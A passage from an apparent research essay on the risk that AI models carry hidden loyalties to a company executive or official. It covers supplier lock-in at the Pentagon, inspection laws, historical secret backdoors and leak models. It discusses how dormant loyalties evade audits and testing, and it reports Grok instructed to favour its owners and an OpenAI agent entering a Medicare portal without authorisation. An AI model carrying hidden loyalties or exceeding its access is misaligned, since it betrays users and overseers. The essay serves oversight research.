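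Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay shows such systems are not "plug and play". Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* attributes some of the delay to the heaviest users, who had built customised workflows around Claude and learned its faults well enough to get the best out of it. An expert it interviewed worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The same habit could let a hidden loyalty in the new model go undetected, because staff who do not yet know how the model normally behaves are poorly placed to notice when it favours somebody.

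A seven-month change of supplier would be too slow to stop an activation of hidden control that is over in days. Seven months is also about four and a half times the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index, so a customer like the Pentagon cannot switch suppliers each time a different company takes the lead. The company that holds the contract when a model becomes deeply embedded will probably keep it through several changes of leader.

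This one case is only a rough guide to how long it takes to replace a model. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's order, so the department had an obvious reason not to disrupt a working tool. CBS News reported that the military used Claude in its first strikes. The six-month deadline also gave staff little reason to finish early. If they had found a backdoor, they would presumably have switched the model off much sooner and accepted the disruption.

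Still, the department kept using a product in combat for months after formally calling it a risk to national security. The argument from exposure depends on discovery ending the hidden control. If the evidence of a loyalty were ambiguous, perhaps because nobody could tell whether the loyalty was deliberate, a customer at war might well keep using the model while it looked for another.

The dispute also shows why waiting is risky for a principal. A company that was the only supplier to the classified cloud at the start of the year had lost that position by October, for reasons unrelated to its models' quality or any hidden behaviour. An executive who had planned to use the position after three years would have lost the chance within the first year. A company can stop meeting the competition threshold because of politics as well as a rival's better product, and a longer wait makes this more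 likely.

The exclusion may not be permanent. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the government's wider ban, describing the government's record for it as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's separate designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

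If the principal were a senior official and not an executive, the government's power to exclude suppliers would help him. He could favour a company that did what he wanted and remove one that refused, without hiding the choice of supplier. Courts offer some protection, as the California ruling shows, but the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises that court's earlier refusal to suspend the designation. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the harm of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war.

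### Will fewer companies supply more of the market?

A few developers already get most of the business from ordinary companies. In late 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on building with language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and the estimate is now a year old, so it gives only a rough picture. Menlo estimated that two years earlier OpenAI had half of the market and Anthropic 12%. By these estimates, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in less time than the principal in the opening story was prepared to wait.

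Forethought expects concentration to increase, partly because the cost of developing frontier models is rising so fast that few organisations can pay it. As an indication of the sums involved, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November stock market listing, the most any listing has raised, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Automated research or a government merger of the projects could increase concentration further.

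The strongest evidence on the other side is that cheaper models stay close behind the best ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A government that distrusted every closed supplier could run an open model on its own machines and accept being slightly behind. But the best open models on Epoch AI's list are Chinese, so an American or European defence ministry would have to trust a foreign base model, with the risk that someone had planted a behaviour in it during pre-training.

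Large buyers can also split their purchases among several developers, as the Pentagon now says it will. So far this has happened after a dispute exposed the buyer's dependence on a supplier. The Pentagon has also excluded one of the two or three strongest developers, so it has more contracts but fewer leading models to choose from.

On present evidence, I would not expect any one company to keep a decisive lead in capability for years, unless automated research changes the pattern. But the local monopoly a principal needs can exist in a competitive market. The Pentagon came to rely on Claude when several rivals had models of similar quality, because only Anthropic had done the work needed to run its model on classified networks.

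### Who may inspect the models

The federal supply chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic comes close to addressing hidden behaviour. The risks that justify excluding a product under this law include someone sabotaging it or maliciously introducing an unwanted function. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic argued that Congress had meant the law for intentional sabotage by hostile actors and that the Pentagon had identified no real risk of this kind. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon did not have to show malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and on occasions when the model had refused tasks, which Anthropic later resolved.

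This law lets a department exclude a supplier it distrusts but gives the department no way to check whether the distrust is justified. A secretly loyal model that never refused an order would raise less suspicion than Claude did.

The European Commission has broader powers to inspect models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents from a company. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also order a company to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover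 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In principle, these powers would support the kind of white-box audit that found hidden objectives in experiments. But the Commission would need a reason to open an evaluation, and a dormant loyalty would not provide one. Companies have to document where their training data came from and how they chose it, and publish a summary, which is much less than giving an inspector the data to search. The rules also apply mainly to models on the European market. They may not cover an internal model used only to help train its successors, and they do not cover systems made only for military use. The fines fall on the company, so they would do little to deter an executive who was about to seize control of a state.

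California's law, in force since January 2026, relies on what companies disclose. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The last duty covers the internal systems that the European rules may miss. However, the law gives the state no right to examine the models or their training data. It also defines catastrophic risk by large-scale deaths, injuries and damage, so a model that secretly favoured its principal would not meet the definition until the principal used it.

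California does more to restrain executives through their staff. A large developer must give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report them, and must share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This would help if a researcher noticed something odd in the training records, but not if an executive worked only through AI systems, because no employee would know.

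New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the Californian law, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to undergo audits from 2028. How much these audits could reveal depends on their scope. An auditor who checks whether a company has followed its published safety rules will mostly read documents, which won't include a chief executive's secret instructions. An auditor who could search stored training data would have the access that Davidson's Plan A requires. Even audits with that access would start too late to protect against a plan that is ready in 2027.

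The White House accord of September 2026 covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Their leaders signed in person, which none of the laws require, and agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could in theory examine hidden behaviour, internal models and training data, if the company allowed it. A board committee would be some check on a chief executive who did not also control the board.

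The pledges to host embedded evaluators come closest to the kind of access that the experiments on audits support. In September OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Evaluators who work inside a company every day could see internal models and training data between releases, when a principal would have to renew a hidden behaviour or pass it to a successor model. Their careers would also not depend on the person they might have to report. But the companies can end the arrangement at any time, and evaluators with employees' access will miss whatever an executive can hide from employees.

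## How long secret programmes and hidden access have lasted in practice

The four cases of secrecy below each resemble latent control in some way. They give some idea of how much people manage to hide from colleagues and inspectors, and for how long.

| Case | How long it stayed hidden | Who knew | Who exposed it | Had it already done its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG's cipher machines | About 50 years, with partial reports along the way | A few people in each of several intelligence services | Journalists who obtained an internal history | Yes, for decades |
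| Volkswagen's emissions software | About six years after the cars went on sale in the United States | Probably dozens of employees by the end | University researchers who measured exhaust on the road | Yes, in about 11 million cars |
| The SolarWinds compromise | About 15 months after the break-in | An unknown number of Russian intelligence officers | A security company that was one of the victims | Yes, for months |
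| The XZ Utils backdoor | More than two years of preparation, then five weeks after release | Unknown | One software engineer | No, as far as anyone knows |

### Decades of hidden ownership at Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it on 12 June 1970. They owned half each until the CIA became sole owner in 1994, and the company lasted until 2018. It sold some customers machines whose encryption the owners could break. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, reports that the company sold to more than sixty countries and that its own employees did not know who owned it.

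The best record of who knew about Crypto AG's hidden ownership comes from a Swiss parliamentary committee's investigation in 2020. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the committee's summary and adds details from the full text, the Swiss foreign intelligence service learned of the ownership in autumn 1993. Only the head of the service, his successors and at most two other employees knew. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it, because the intelligence service did not tell its political superiors what it knew. The defence minister did not learn of it until 19 August 2019. The Local (2020) reports that the committee was concerned that this showed gaps in control over the service.

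Some people who could have ended the secrecy preferred not to know more. In 2017 the Swiss intelligence director learned how his organisation could decrypt the machines' messages, and declined a note about what to do next. His successor received a similar briefing two years later, asked for a written paper and told the minister.

The secret that Crypto AG's cipher machines were rigged had been leaking for a long time. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, and an American newspaper described the rigged machines in December 1995. Customers kept buying, partly because many had neither the money nor the expertise to switch to something safer. The full story came out in February 2020, after an internal CIA history of almost 100 pages reached journalists. The BND had received a copy in about 2005. The full exposure therefore came from a written record rather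 than from fifty years of human contact, which supports Banerjee's view that recorded instructions to AI systems could give a plotter away.

Of the four cases, this one most closely resembles an executive planting a loyalty in his own company's models. The owners controlled the design, so they could build the weakness into each new generation of machine. Without that control their advantage would probably have decayed, because knowledge of encryption methods can quickly lose its value, as the Swiss committee observed. Most customers could not check what they had bought. The Swiss authorities could inspect the devices and influence their design, and the committee concluded that Crypto AG never sold them weak ones. Another Swiss maker did sell them weak devices, and the defence ministry fixed the weakness after learning of it some time between 2002 and 2008.

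Crypto AG's owners could use their access every day and keep it, because reading people's messages does not reveal that you are reading them. Someone using hidden control over an AI system to seize power could not do the same. The case is therefore evidence about how long people can keep such control in place, but not about what happens after they activate it.

### Volkswagen's cars and the limits of testing

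Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected when a car was in a laboratory emissions test, kept emissions low during the test, and let them rise on the road. Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year and eventually put the software in about 11 million vehicles worldwide, all of which had passed their official tests.

The discovery was accidental. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from some cars while driving them. In May 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted what the software did only in September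 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve the next year's models.

Many insiders had kept quiet. According to Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi destroyed documents as the investigation advanced. One employee told Californian regulators the truth in August 2015, against his superiors' instructions. But by then the road measurements had given the regulators reason to press for an answer, and he might never have spoken without those measurements.

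Road measurements worked because the cars produced excess emissions whenever they were driven outside official tests, so anyone with the right equipment could detect the problem. A dormant loyalty would give testers nothing comparable to measure. The sixteen months between the published measurements and the company's admission are perhaps more relevant. During that time the company passed off a deliberate design as an accident, even though the evidence was public and the regulators were competent and suspicious. This would be easier still with an AI model, because training often has unintended effects.

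### Two attacks through trusted software

In 2019 hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texan company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. From March 2020 its routine updates contained a backdoor. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and the hackers exploited far fewer. The White House later said that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised. The American government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

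The security company FireEye discovered the attack in December 2020. Its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone for one employee's login, and traced the intrusion back to the SolarWinds update. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the US Justice Department had already seen unusual traffic in May 2020 from a server running Orion. Its investigators brought in outside experts and questioned SolarWinds, but nobody found the cause, so the hackers had about six more months before they were discovered.

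The XZ Utils backdoor took more than two years to prepare and was exposed less than two months after its release. XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in late 2021, did useful work, and gradually won the trust of its overworked volunteer maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that could have given its owner access to many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to one of his machines took about half a second longer than it should, and he traced the delay to the backdoor. He announced it on 29 March, before the compromised version had reached the stable releases that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or how many people used the name.

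More than two years of work on this plan raised no alarm that anyone acted on, but the compromised product was exposed after five weeks in circulation. Exposure seems to depend less on how long a plot runs than on how many capable people encounter the product and whether it does anything they could notice. If so, the argument that waiting is dangerous for a principal is strongest after a compromised model enters wide use, and weak while he is still preparing it.

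Freund's discovery was also lucky. A more efficient backdoor would have caused no delay, and the compromised version would probably have spread to stable releases within months.

### Where AI models differ from these cases

Both software attacks left code that investigators could read. Once Freund suspected XZ Utils, he could examine the program himself and prove to others what was in it. A customer who suspects that a model has a hidden loyalty usually has no copy of its weights, and even with a copy could not read the loyalty in them as a programmer reads code. The SolarWinds hackers also had to communicate with the systems they had entered, whereas a loyalty to a famous principal might need no messages.

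Other differences favour the defenders. Every copy of a compromised model carries the same hidden behaviour, so proof from one copy applies to all of them, whereas investigators had to work out separately what the SolarWinds hackers had done to each victim. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, while Volkswagen had to recall millions of cars and Crypto AG's customers kept their machines for years. AI systems also talk to millions of people, who might notice something odd if the hidden behaviour shows in conversations at all.

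An average duration from these four cases would be misleading, because they range from five weeks to fifty years. The cases were also already famous before anyone compared them with AI, and they were famous because they had become public.

### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist David Grimes tried to put numbers on how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each person who knows has the same small chance p of exposing the secret in a year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If N people know, the chance that at least one leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. He treats this as a constant hazard, so the chance L that the secret has come out after t years is:

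L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

To estimate p, he took three secrets that insiders had exposed. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. Setting L to 0.5 gives p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

| Exposed secret | People Grimes counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
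| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

He then used the lowest rate, about four chances in a million, to be generous to conspirators. At that rate, a group can have at most 1,257 members if it is to keep its risk of exposure below 5% over ten years.

The table below applies the formula to a plot with ten insiders and one with ten thousand, using his lowest and highest rates.

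| Insiders | Years | Chance of a leak at the lowest rate | Chance of a leak at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 11% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 70% | almost 100% |

While the risk of a leak is small, it is roughly p × N × t, so having ten times as many insiders raises it as much as waiting ten times as long. Ten people keeping a secret for thirty years run about the same risk as ten thousand keeping it for eleven days, since both add up to about 300 person-years. A principal can therefore offset a long wait by telling fewer people. The survival formula's assumed leak hazard of 5% a year would correspond to about 12,500 insiders at Grimes's lowest rate and about 210 at his highest. If his rates are anywhere near right, 5% is far too high for a plot of ten.

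The handful of Swiss officials who knew about Crypto AG are consistent with this. Even if five of them had known for all 26 years, the chance that any of them would leak it would be only about 3% at his highest rate.

### The correction and the criticisms

Readers found a mistake within days of publication. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as members die, but he put the changing number of people into a formula that requires a constant one. Some of his curves then rose and fell again, as if a secret could become less exposed with time. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product of time and hazard with a sum of the hazard over the whole period:

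L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), where φ(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(t)

The corrected curves only rise. The main results assumed a constant number of people and did not change, and neither do the examples above.

The formula's result also depends, oddly, on whether time is measured in years or weeks. The term 1 − (1 − p)^N can never exceed 1, so the hazard cannot exceed one leak per unit of time, however many people know. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) uses weeks and calculates that a plot involving about 2.1 million telecoms employees would have an even chance of exposure after five weeks. With the same number of people and the same leak rate, the yearly formula gives about 36 weeks. For groups of a few thousand or fewer, the difference is negligible.

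The estimates of p are a more serious weakness. Another reader objected in the same discussion that three cases cannot support a general rate when the rate in one is more than fifty times higher than in the other two. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. I think both are right, so the model is better at showing how the risk scales than at predicting a particular leak.

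Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes counted everyone who worked at an institution, when far fewer people knew its secret. For PRISM, Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency and acknowledged that the true figure was probably much lower. If only 300 people had known, the same method would give a leak rate per insider a hundred times higher, and ten insiders would have about a 4% chance of a leak over ten years instead of 0.04%. Hagen's objection therefore suggests that large institutions are safer for conspirators than Grimes claimed, although each insider is more likely to leak.

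Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that his company was helping the NSA collect data, and two NSA employees raised the alarm before Edward Snowden did. Little changed until Snowden produced documents in 2013. Researchers on the Tuskegee study had published its results in medical journals for years, and a group of black professionals sent two leading newspapers an editorial denouncing it, with no result. The Justice Department's unexplained traffic in the SolarWinds case was a leak of this kind, as were the press reports about Crypto AG. A model of exposure would need a second stage, in which somebody with the power to act believes the leak.

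Among the critics, David Coady, whom Hagen quotes, makes the point most relevant to seizures of power. He argues that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, because many plots need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. For latent control, Grimes's formula should therefore count only the years until activation.

### Secrets that never came out

Grimes could only study secrets that had been exposed. He recognised that this might make his estimate of the leak rate too high, but he thought his other cautious choices outweighed this effect.

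The effect can be large. Suppose 100 groups each start a secret today, and each secret has a 2% chance of coming out in any year. After ten years about 18 will have come out, on average a little under five years after they began. A researcher who applied Grimes's method to only those 18 would estimate the chance of exposure at about 14% a year, seven times the true figure. Nobody outside the other 82 groups would know how many secrets remained.

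The bias persists as the record grows. The longest-lasting secrets enter it last, and some never do, so any list of known cases contains too high a share of secrets that failed quickly. A complete list of the cases known in 1980 would have left out Crypto AG. Destroyed records add to the bias. Between 2011 and 2014 the Swiss intelligence service destroyed correspondence with foreign partners that it was supposed to keep, and the committee could not be sure that all the important papers on Crypto AG had survived.

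A researcher can partly correct for this by studying secrets that had to end on a known date, such as files that a government must declassify after thirty years. The files would show how many programmes stayed secret for the whole period as well as how many leaked. But they would cover only official secrets, whose keepers had security clearances and faced prison for talking. An executive's private plot has neither safeguard, and its members could expect punishment for taking part, which might make them more inclined to confess or much less.

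### What the AI cases add

Hidden favouritism in AI products has come to light quickly so far. In February 2025, within days of the launch of xAI's Grok 3, users found that it had standing instructions to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said that an employee had added the instruction without approval. In May, another unauthorised change made Grok bring up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed within hours, and xAI then began to publish Grok's standing instructions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a case from July, when Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views. Users noticed within days because the product displayed its searches.

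In all three cases the odd behaviour appeared in ordinary answers that thousands of people were reading. The first two also came from written instructions, which users could sometimes get the model to repeat. The February case is still a warning about internal controls, because one employee changed how a widely used model treated its owner and nobody at the company stopped the change beforehand.

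Discovery took much longer when an AI system acted unobserved. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, at least six weeks later. A principal using AI systems to take control of a state would need far less time.

The Grok cases and the Medicare incident are evidence about how quickly people notice unwanted behaviour once it has happened. They suggest that the speed depends on whether the behaviour happens in front of users or in an agent's work that only the company can see. None of them was a planned dormant implant. The agent in the Medicare incident was not trying to hide from its developer on a principal's behalf, so a deliberate plot might stay hidden for longer than that incident did.

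### Protection for people who speak up

Whether an insider leaks depends partly on what they would lose by it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* takes up the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if leaving it carries little penalty and brings large rewards. Snowden fits this idea poorly, since he spoke out despite facing prosecution and exile. Most people are less determined, and a constant leak rate like Grimes's doesn't account for how much a company or government can change the odds of a leak.

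Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After journalists reported this, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the agreements.

California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. It also forbids them to punish employees for reporting dangers if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or somebody at the company with the authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. A contractor, or an engineer who works on data pipelines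 and finds a strange batch of training examples, may not qualify. California's older rules also protect employees who report breaches of the law to the authorities. Neither set of rules clearly covers somebody who goes to the press first.

The European Union's protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026 its general directive on whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it can protect people who go public, for example when they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities will not act. The European AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous reports. But a report has to concern a breach of the Act, so the doubt about internal models applies here too.

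The United States has no equivalent federal law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or violations of federal law involving AI, and would stop companies from making them waive those rights. A worker outside California therefore depends mostly on state rules, which vary, and on federal protections designed for other industries, such as those for people who report securities fraud.

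These protections deal with retaliation, but proving the claim may be a harder problem for an insider at an AI company. Klein and Snowden described the same kind of surveillance, but Snowden could show the agency's own documents. Somebody who suspected a secret loyalty would need training data, the instructions that shaped it, or a saved copy of the model, and most of those are trade secrets that staff are not allowed to remove. A channel to an official who can demand the records and has experts to examine them would therefore be more useful than the right to speak to a journalist.
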